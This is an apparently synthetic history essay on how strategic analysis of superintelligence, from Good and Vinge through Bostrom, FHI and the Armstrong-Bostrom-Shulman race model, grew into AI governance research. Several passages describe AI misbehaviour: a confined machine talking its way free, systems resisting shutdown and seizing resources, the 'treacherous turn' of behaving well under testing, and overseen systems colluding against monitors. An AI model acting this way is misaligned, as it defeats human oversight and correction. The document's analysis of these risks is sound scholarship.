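# How strategic analysis of advanced AI shaped AI governance as a research field

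## What AI governance is as a research field, and how its origins can be studied

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Its researchers ask, for example, whether an international body could inspect large AI projects, or how rival developers might agree not to cut corners on safety. From the early 2000s onwards, a small group of writers argued that the arrival of machines more capable than people would be a problem of strategy and politics as well as engineering, and part of the field grew out of their arguments.

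Allan Dafoe gave an early statement of this part of the field's task in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of undated conference slides that cite work from 2017. Dafoe, a political scientist, was then at Yale and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. He described the AI governance problem as that of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that would "best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI". "Advanced AI" here means systems, present or expected, capable enough to change the balance of power, the economy or human safety. The definition therefore treats the problem as global rather than national, and it leaves out most of the software that already sorts job applications or sets insurance premiums.

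Later definitions are looser. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which treats control over computing hardware as a tool of governance, defines the field as the study or practice of local and global systems that govern AI or should govern it. This definition adds "local" and drops "advanced". The wording is still similar, since both texts list governance systems as norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, in that order. The 2024 paper credits its definition to Hua and Belfield (2021), so if the phrase began with Dafoe, the paper received it indirectly.

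Researchers have not settled on a name for the field. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, calls it "advanced AI governance" and finds that key terms are often unclear in its debates. *Components of Strategic Clarity*, a draft by an insider, prefers "long-term AI governance" and dates the field from the research agenda that Dafoe published in 2018. A companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, divides the work into research that clarifies the problem, identifies options, or recommends action. A history of the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for the international control of atomic energy would help clarify the problem, while a study of what governments could do with control over AI chips would help identify options.

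### Governance, safety, ethics and policy

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, but its practitioners disagree about which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad conception, covering any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, with a narrow one, confined mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. They recommend the broad conception, but show that many researchers and organisations who profess it use the narrow one in practice. A history has to follow that practice, because for most of the period AI safety centred on loss of control and catastrophe. According to Sandberg (2024), in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI took up governance out of a different concern, that even a complete technical solution would not ensure that developers used it.

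AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI systems. Its topics overlap heavily with those of AI governance. Dafoe's slides list fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy among the near-term governance challenges, and autonomous weapons among the more extreme ones. The fields differ more in their research communities than in their subjects. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and whose advice policymakers seek. It distinguishes this community from parallel ones that work on well-documented, present-day harms. The two sides have quarrelled over attention and money, though that dispute needs separate evidence.

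Day-to-day AI policy is what governments draft, adopt and enforce, which is narrower than AI governance. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) includes binding law, voluntary standards, industry norms and the habits of individual design teams in governance. An official who writes rules for police use of face recognition is making AI policy, and may never have come across an argument about superintelligence.

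Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains of interest. A developer who reached it well before anyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Rivals who believe this have a reason to sacrifice safety for speed, a pressure called race dynamics. Writers who made this argument thought the sequence led to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Strategic analysis is the study of who might build advanced AI, when and with what incentives, and of which actions would change the outcome. One proposed action is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Many who took up these ideas came to them through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence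 and argument to decide how to do the most good with money and careers, or through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

### More than one root

Much of what is now called AI governance developed independently of these ideas. Schiff traces the study of algorithmic fairness to the mid-2010s, when academics and journalists drew attention to bias and similar faults that computer scientists could hope to measure and fix. Specialists, journals and conferences followed. The two best-known conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), both first met in early 2018, before Dafoe's agenda appeared. Data protection is much older, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on it for signature in 1981. Diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, and lawyers had long argued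 over liability for machines. These separate lines of work have since overlapped with the strategic analysis of advanced AI. For example, FHI's proposal for a "windfall clause", a mechanism to spread the profits of advanced AI widely, appeared in the 2020 AIES proceedings.

The root of AI governance examined here goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it stayed under control. Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1993, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. These dates come from the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*. Bostrom published a paper on the ethics of advanced AI in 2003, founded FHI in 2005, and published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on how machines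 might surpass people and escape their control, in 2014. Dafoe started FHI's governance programme in 2017 and published its agenda in 2018. In 2021 the group left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a year later 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. In 2024 FHI closed and the European Union adopted its AI Act. The United States and the United Kingdom criticised the commitments proposed at a summit in Paris in 2025, and the publisher Edward Elgar announced a 2026 handbook on the global governance of AI.

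### What would show that a text had influence

A book can precede a policy and resemble it without having influenced it. The best evidence of influence is a record that connects a named person's reading of the book to something that person then did, such as making a decision, a grant or a hire. A note written at the time for another purpose deserves more trust than a tribute written years later on request.

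The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge is linked to FHI through Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, who became the centre's founding executive director. *Superintelligence* came out too late to have prompted the founding, since *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates the centre to 2012 and the book to July 2014. Bostrom's earlier papers or personal contact remain possible causes. The wiki dates the centre's launch to 2013, which makes no difference here, but a one-year discrepancy could reverse the order of events that were closer together.

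Timing can also be evidence of influence. Three months after the book appeared, Elon Musk called AI probably "our biggest existential threat", and he later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. This timing is consistent with the book having influenced Musk, but on its own it is equally consistent with his having been worried already.

A plausible account of what would have happened without the text is harder to give. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence at some length in a 2004 book, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later judged in a post that he had reached the subject independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The idea was therefore available to others, but no field formed around Posner's book. This is only one case, but it suggests that argument needed staff, money and years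 of repetition behind it.

Influence may also run both ways. Dafoe's slides quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warning in January 2017 against a "harmful race to the finish". The quotation is consistent with three explanations. Hassabis may have reached this view independently. He may have taken it from FHI, since he spoke at its conference in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees. Or FHI may have learned from him.

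The most serious rival cause is progress in AI itself. Sandberg places the rise of governance questions in the context of the deep learning revolution of the 2010s, when many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data overtook older methods. Schiff reports that the spread of generative AI in late 2022 largely blindsided European officials who had worked on AI for years, and that new concepts such as "frontier models" entered the policy debate within a few years. One could therefore argue that the technology would have produced a field of AI governance even without Bostrom. The early writers might still have changed the field's timing or content by having people and proposals ready when governments wanted them. Schiff thinks institutions responded fairly fast, and suggests that the numerous actors in AI governance had perhaps built some capacity to do so. FHI's circle would be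 only one part of that group.

Rivalry between states, lobbying by companies and donors' prior convictions may also have shaped the field. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, whom the wiki names as key funders of the early AI safety organisations, were funding such work before 2012. If a donor already agreed with a book, their support is weak evidence that the book persuaded anyone.

### Two insider accounts

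*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published online in Transformer, observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. As a result, much of the historical record is in forum posts, grant pages and institutional reports. Participants wrote most of this record, and two documents in it matter more than the rest.

The first to appear was the University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, an impact case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. The UK's higher education funding bodies use this exercise to grade university research, including its effects outside academia, and the grades help decide how they share out public money. Oxford therefore wrote the case study to get credit for its research's effects. The form allows about 750 words on impact and ten corroborating sources, and has no section for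 other causes of those effects.

Claims about policy influence need careful reading. Oxford says that FHI researchers "informed" policy, and that a House of Lords committee made recommendations "following testimony" from Bostrom in October 2017. "Following" means only that the recommendations came after the testimony. One of them was to fund more doctoral places in AI, which is an odd conclusion to draw from a warning about where AI research may lead. Another, that grant applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their work, is much closer to FHI's concerns.

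Figures for a work's reach can also be misleading. Oxford claims that *Superintelligence* reached more than seven million people, which matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk on two websites (4.8 million and 2.2 million). But one person can account for several views, and watching the talk is not the same as reading the book. The book's sales of over 250,000 copies are a better measure of attention, though they don't measure influence.

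The case study is strongest where it cites evidence that others can check. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. In a post that Oxford dates to September 2016, its chief executive named *Superintelligence* among the reasons that convinced him the risk was important. The post is public, predates the case study by more than four years, and links the book to a funder's decisions. But the book was one reason among several, so it cannot be credited with the whole sum. Oxford also cites an email of October 2020 in which a programme officer at Open Philanthropy praises FHI as an "invaluable pioneer". This is weaker evidence, because by then the grant-maker had made two large grants to FHI, of £1.6 million and £13.3 million by Sandberg's figures, and had reason to think well of its choice.

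Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, wrote the final report in 2024, after Oxford had closed the institute. He warns on the first page that it will be neither unbiased nor complete, and likens it to an oral history by some of the members. He also concedes that his list of topics may look like claiming credit, and that for many of them associates elsewhere did most of the field-building. By field-building he means convincing other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that they can make progress on it, drawing up agendas, setting up organisations and helping to direct money towards it. Admissions that go against the author's interest are among the more trustworthy parts of such a document. The account of the closure is less trustworthy, because Sandberg blames the bureaucracy of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and nobody from the faculty gives the other side, although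 he grants that FHI neglected university politics.

His dates also need checking. Sandberg writes that with the events of 2017 the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI", but his own footnote dates the plan, Dafoe's agenda, to 2018. Oxford also dates the governance centre to 2018, perhaps because the 2017 programme took a new form. He dates a conference in Puerto Rico to 2015 in the text and to January 2016 in a caption. These discrepancies are small, but they matter because claims about influence depend partly on the order of events.

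Agreement between the two documents is weak evidence, because both rely on the memories and papers of the same small group. Confirmation has to come from people with no stake in FHI's reputation, such as the clerks who recorded a committee's reasons, or from papers that a funder or ministry produced before anyone asked about Bostrom's role.

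## The arguments that made advanced AI a strategic problem

### From Good to Bostrom

The earliest texts in this tradition contain very little politics. I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he gave the question of how to control it half a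 sentence.

Later writers kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion without urging haste. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also starts from Good's proposal, but it states the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

Much of that change came through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea, among them human extinction. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His main addition was the argument that competition would keep progress going even if every government understood and feared the threat, because the economic and military advantages of automation are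 so large that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within what felt to them like a few years, the prisoners would surely find some "helpful advice" to give their masters that would set them free. He thought rules built into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted machine, and human competition would favour the unrestricted one. This outlined the race argument twenty years before anyone at FHI modelled it. But Vinge thought the outcome was inevitable and that people had only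 some freedom to set the initial conditions.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classed risks by scope, intensity and probability, and reserved the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. People have learned to handle floods, epidemics and even world wars by trial and error, but that cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, so people have to think about such disasters in advance. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* turned this idea into a rule he called maxipok, under which altruists should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

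Bostrom's 2002 paper devotes little space to AI. "Badly programmed superintelligence" gets one paragraph, fourth in a list of causes of extinction ordered roughly from most to least probable, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in. Bostrom's example is a machine that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The paper also discusses arms races, in which each side has an incentive to escalate and perhaps to strike first. Bostrom already had most of the parts of a political argument about AI, but he applied them to nanotechnology.

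*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that the definition sets the threshold needlessly high and demotes disasters that cause mass suffering without ending humanity. This objection does not affect the reasoning about machines, but it matters for priorities, because the threshold determines how much attention a speculative technology receives compared with a war or a famine.

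In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished what a machine could do from what it would do. He remarked in his draft that he knew of no major works on the chapter's subject to cite. Yudkowsky (2006) described a "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", which is to conclude that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them the size of cities. The argument gives no reason why the superintelligence would want to. He found the same gap in predictions that AI will exterminate people and that it will cure their diseases. Human minds, he argued, are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so intuitions about what a clever being would want don't apply to machines. He also distinguished technical failure, where the builders misunderstand how their own code works, from philosophical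 failure, where the code works as intended but the builders intended the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky also expected a system's abilities to jump suddenly once it passed some critical threshold, much like a nuclear pile going critical. He still saw the problem mainly as one for AI's builders to solve. He compared strategies by how many people needed to cooperate, and had more faith in those that a small group could carry out alone, which is nearly the opposite of a governance programme.

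### How one chapter became a book

In 2009 Bostrom started to write a book about existential risk in general. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon got out of hand, because the problem of self-improving systems proved much deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a long research project and then *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own, and the institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. FHI members had talked about the risk from AI for years, but it became a core part of their academic research only during the work on the book.

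In *Superintelligence*, published by a university press, Bostrom combined ideas from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky into a single argument that begins with a forecast about machines and ends with a question about world order. The University of Oxford says the book "consolidated" existing arguments. That description is more accurate than the university's other claim, that the book ended a "distinct lack of rigorous mainstream and academic exploration" of the subject.

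### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom begins by claiming that machines may become more intelligent than people. He describes several routes, including conventional AI research and detailed emulation of a human brain, and says that having several makes it more likely that one will succeed. He cites surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040, though he puts little weight on the date. He sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since software can run faster than neurons and copy itself.

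Bostrom's book models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the "optimisation power" applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. Optimisation power grows slowly while people do the work. Once the system does much of the work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and growth becomes explosive unless recalcitrance rises about as quickly. Bostrom distinguishes a slow take-off, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes, hours or days. He considers the slow one the least likely. The ratio can't be used to predict the speed of a take-off, because nobody has measured recalcitrance near the human level.

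The speed of the take-off affects whether one project can finish before its competitors start. Bostrom finds that the leader in past races for strategic technologies was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the take-off lasts decades, a one-year lead means little and many projects will go through it side by side, but if it lasts a week, the leader will finish before the runner-up begins and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to rule the world, but Bostrom thinks that a project with a superintelligent system would face fewer of the risks and internal divisions that held the American government back. The result might be a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

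The most powerful system would not necessarily have good goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also argues that very different final goals would give systems some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, which he calls instrumental convergence. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore come into conflict with people even if it did not hate them. Testing may not reveal the problem, since a system with bad goals would do best to behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong, a possibility Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". The least controversial of these claims is that machines will not be good by default. Responding to a list of the argument's premises, an economics writer on Econlib (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically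 nice", but found the other formulations too full of jargon to know whether he agreed.

The problem described so far could be purely technical. A careful developer with no competitors could spend fifty years working out what goals to give its system and how to instill them. Competition makes the problem political, because a developer with rivals may not use a known method of building a safe system if that method is slow. Engineering also cannot solve a second political problem, which is that a system that obeyed its makers perfectly would still leave them in charge of everyone else.

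Bostrom concludes that it matters who builds the first superintelligence and under what agreements. He recommends that projects collaborate, preferably early, while nobody knows who is ahead and all can gain from a promise to share. He proposes a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also wants researchers to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For the near term, he calls for strategic analysis and for people and institutions able to do it. In a 2017 paper, he examined one such strategic question, how open AI research should be.

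### A model of the race

Bostrom and two colleagues had studied the effect of rivalry before the book appeared. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carl Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there, so the paper came out of both organisations that had taken up the subject early.

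Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

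Suppose that there are two teams, that both capabilities are public, and that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

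*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result and explain that, at this point, the follower's gain from winning does not compensate for the extra risk.

With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 0.5. The follower is then indifferent, because holding back is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and overtaking is worth at most 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.7. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken. The teams' skill and their knowledge of how to build a safe system are the same in all these cases. Only their feelings about each other's success differ,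 and diplomacy could in principle change those.

The paper then models what happens when teams know less. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, where a large µ means skill counts for more than risk-taking. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
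| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Throughout the model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads and a rival is close behind. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge varies, and public knowledge can be safer when enmity (*e*) and µ are both low. For two teams with *e* and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

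Additional teams increase the risk when capabilities are public and when nobody knows them. When each team knows only its own capability, additional teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners on safety gains little time. They admit that some of these aims conflict, since the secrecy that can lower the risk also makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Their model implies that an inspectorate that published every laboratory's progress could, under some conditions, make the race more dangerous.

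The model assumes that the first AI will be transformative, so it cannot support Bostrom's claim that the winner would take everything. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In the discussion thread *AI arms race*, one reader suggested that teams might need some safety for their systems to work at all, and another wanted to add a government regulator. Either change could remove much of the incentive to take risks. The model's percentages therefore illustrate how the incentives interact and should not be read as estimates for an actual race.

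### Would one project pull ahead?

Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, disputed the claim on which the race depends. He and Yudkowsky debated it in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, and the collected exchange runs to more than 700 pages with later additions. Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which claims that its tools improve one another so quickly that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Few investors would believe this of an ordinary firm, and Hanson asked why they should believe it of an AI project. He argued that most innovations are small, come from many places and leak to competitors. Farming and industry each raised the rate of economic growth enormously, but no single village or factory took over the world as a result.

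Hanson could thus accept very rapid change but denied that it would happen in one place. When *Superintelligence* came out, he praised its analysis of what would follow from a local intelligence explosion but complained that Bostrom had given hardly any argument for expecting one.

Yudkowsky answered that minds differ from factories. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human, so little that a small group of programmers could supply what it needed at first. The large language models of the 2020s learned from enormous amounts of text on very expensive hardware. This counts against that part of his case, but it does not settle whether a system, once built, could improve itself faster than competitors could copy it. In his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky devoted a section to local and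 distributed explosions and described the economics of the subject as an open problem.

The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI when the world already contains billions of people. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with answers, replies that software has advantages over brains in speed, copying and coordinating goals. This answers Deutsch well, but not Hanson, because competitors would have copyable software too.

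The dispute is hard to settle by observation. Yudkowsky has since said that he expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly dies, with no period of spectacular growth first. On that view, years of steady progress are not evidence against a sudden jump, because both sides would expect to see them. A policymaker who waits for data to settle the dispute may therefore wait too long.

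If Hanson is right, governing AI would be much more like regulating other industries. Many firms would hold systems of similar power, courts and insurers would have time to learn from accidents, and competition law would matter more than a treaty about a single project. Developers would have less reason to race, since second place would still be valuable. But an agreement among a few leading developers would cover less of the danger, and inspectors would have many more places to visit. People could accept gradual progress and still think the subject important. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* argues that a soft take-off seems more likely and responds to Bostrom's case for a hard one, but it still calls AI ethics and policy a very important field for altruists.

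### Would there be an agent at all?

Drexler's 2019 objection continued his old disagreement with Vinge about whether people could use superhuman machines safely. By then he was a senior research fellow at FHI, which published his *Reframing Superintelligence* as a technical report. Bostrom had usually pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world over long periods. Drexler argued that AI development instead produces services, such as systems that translate, design circuits or prove theorems. Each does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. As developers automate more of their own research, these services would improve faster and faster, and together they could reach superintelligent ability in every field. The self-improvement that Good described would happen across a whole industry, with people choosing what to build.

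Drexler allowed that people might build general agents, but he considered them one optional product among many. He argued that by the time anyone built one, the world would already have very capable services, including some for testing and monitoring other systems. He also thought that people could do great harm by misusing services.

If he is right, the central question for governance changes from who develops advanced AI first to who may use which services and for what. Governance would focus first on licensing, access controls, protection against misuse, and the danger that one company or state might control most of the research system. The goals of a single machine would be one concern among several. Developers could also make AI safer through their choice of architecture, for example by not combining services into a system that pursues open-ended goals.

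Critics replied that market pressure would lead companies to build agents anyway. Gwern Branwen had argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems which act for themselves are more useful than systems which only advise, and that they learn better because they can choose their own data and experiments. Companies have since begun selling general-purpose agents, so the commercial pressure he described was real. But these agents still rely on many separate tools, which also fits Drexler's picture.

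Using some AI systems to watch others may also fail. If twenty systems are much cleverer than their overseers and would do better by cooperating, the overseers may not be able to stop them. Drexler's answer depends on keeping the services narrow and giving them no stake in one another's survival. The main question is whether developers will keep their services narrow when a rival offers something more general. Vinge raised the same difficulty in 1993 about rules for machines.

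### How good were the classic arguments?

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, examined Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments in a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, and a long 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He found the arguments weaker than their influence would suggest. He thought, first, that they relied on a sudden leap from unimpressive systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones, and that their proponents had done little to show why such a leap should happen. If progress is gradual, he argued, people will see weaker systems misbehave and can correct them before the stakes become extreme.

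Garfinkel's most original criticism concerned orthogonality, the idea that intelligence and goals can be combined in any way. This may be true of possible minds, but engineers don't pick minds at random. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's parts would not fly, but flying is still fairly safe because engineers choose arrangements that work. He observed that developers usually give a system its abilities and its goals in the same process. If a household robot scrubs the floor but injures the cat, the defect in its values means that it does not yet work, and nobody would sell it. As developers get better at making systems do complicated things, they may also get better at specifying what they want.

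Garfinkel wanted to know why so many people had changed their careers because of arguments that few had examined in print. He did not conclude that the risk was negligible or that people should stop working on it.

The treacherous turn is the obvious reply. A system that understands its situation may perform well in tests because its makers will change it if it does not, in which case its good behaviour shows very little about its goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, raised a related worry. It argued that training selects a system for its results, and that a system may get good results while pursuing a different aim from the one its developers intended. This argument answers Garfinkel on his own terms, because it concerns what a training process would produce rather than the space of all possible minds. It does not establish how often the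 aims would differ, or whether the difference would be large enough to matter.

Others argued that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden leap in capability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in 2019 how people might gradually lose control as they hand over more decisions to systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people value. In a report finished in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking systems into premises, assigned each a probability, and estimated the overall risk at about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. The estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it, but listing the premises lets critics dispute them individually. By contrast, *The Problem*, a recent restatement of the case for alarm, argues that AI would advance rapidly from human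 level to superintelligence, and concludes that only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe.

For governance, this disagreement is largely about when to act. If Garfinkel is right, governments can base their rules on what they observe, with better testing, accident reporting and stricter duties as evidence of danger accumulates. They would also have reason to look harder at how AI might destabilise relations between states, which could happen even if no machine had bad goals. But if a capable system can hide its faults, or if change comes too quickly for a second attempt, this evidence will arrive late or not at all, and the important agreements will have to be in place before anyone can prove they are needed.

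## How the arguments became research agendas

*Superintelligence* gave social scientists little they could study directly, since nobody can observe how competing firms would treat a machine that does not exist. Between 2016 and 2018, Bostrom, Dafoe and their colleagues at FHI broke the book's large claims into smaller questions. Disciplines such as the economics of innovation and the history of arms control already had methods for answering several of them.

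### Should developers publish their work?

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a year of argument about openness after the announcement of OpenAI. Many people feared that secrecy would let a small group build general AI and choose its values. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom accepted that openness might prevent such a monopoly but thought that some kinds of openness could be dangerous. FHI issued the paper as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017.

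Bostrom starts with the near future, asking whether openness speeds up AI progress and whether faster progress is good. Copying an algorithm costs almost nothing, so publishing it spreads the benefits, but firms that cannot profit from their ideas have less reason to pay for research. A rule that pushed everyone towards openness could therefore slow progress. One laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed it up, although Bostrom cites an economic model in which such publishing drives out so much commercial research that growth falls. He also explains that companies publish voluntarily because able young researchers prefer employers who let them display their skill.

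He thinks faster progress would be good in the near and medium term. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, and automated vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He expects economic growth to outweigh any harm to employment or equality. He finds good effects from military uses and surveillance "perhaps at least equally plausible" as bad ones. This is the weakest part of the paper, because it lists possible benefits and harms without measuring either.

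Bostrom's main long-run worry is that publishing code and scientific results would narrow the gap between competitors just before advanced AI arrives. In the race model he had written with Armstrong and Shulman, the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the teams' enmity. If publication halves a lead of 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.6, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Openness about goals could have the opposite effect, because teams that know and trust each other's aims have less reason to fear losing. If enmity also halved, safety would return to 0.5. Bostrom also favours openness about safety techniques and wants outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans.

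Bostrom's verdict depends partly on whose welfare counts. People alive today may want AI soon enough to benefit from it, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a long delay to reduce the risk of extinction. In slides, Bostrom (2017) advised "openness for now", along with work on the ability to withhold results later. He left open whether a community used to publishing could stop in time.

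### A method for people who disagree about politics

Bostrom next worked with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, another researcher at FHI, to describe good policy for superintelligence without first settling what a good society is. In the 2016 version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, they wrote that such machines "could plausibly be developed" within decades or a century. By 2018 they called this a "speculative prospect" and declined to argue that it was likely. The final version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), appeared as a book chapter.

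They call their method a "vector field" approach. For someone who gives economic equality a weight *X* in present politics, they ask what weight, *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*), the same person should give it in circumstances *Y*, the special conditions of a transition to superintelligence. A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of *X*, but if the new circumstances give both of them reason to raise it, they can agree on the direction of change while still disagreeing about how much weight equality should end up with. The vector field is the set of arrows showing how each starting position should move.

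The resulting recommendations fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. For example, superintelligence might make it easy to invent a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, so almost everyone should care more than usual about the ability of states to coordinate. It might also lengthen human lives enormously, which gives people who want that benefit a reason to prefer faster development. Bostrom and colleagues exclude any recommendation that would defeat itself if everyone followed it. They would not recommend that two rivals attack each other more, for instance, even if each gained a stronger reason to do so, because nobody would want that as a general rule.

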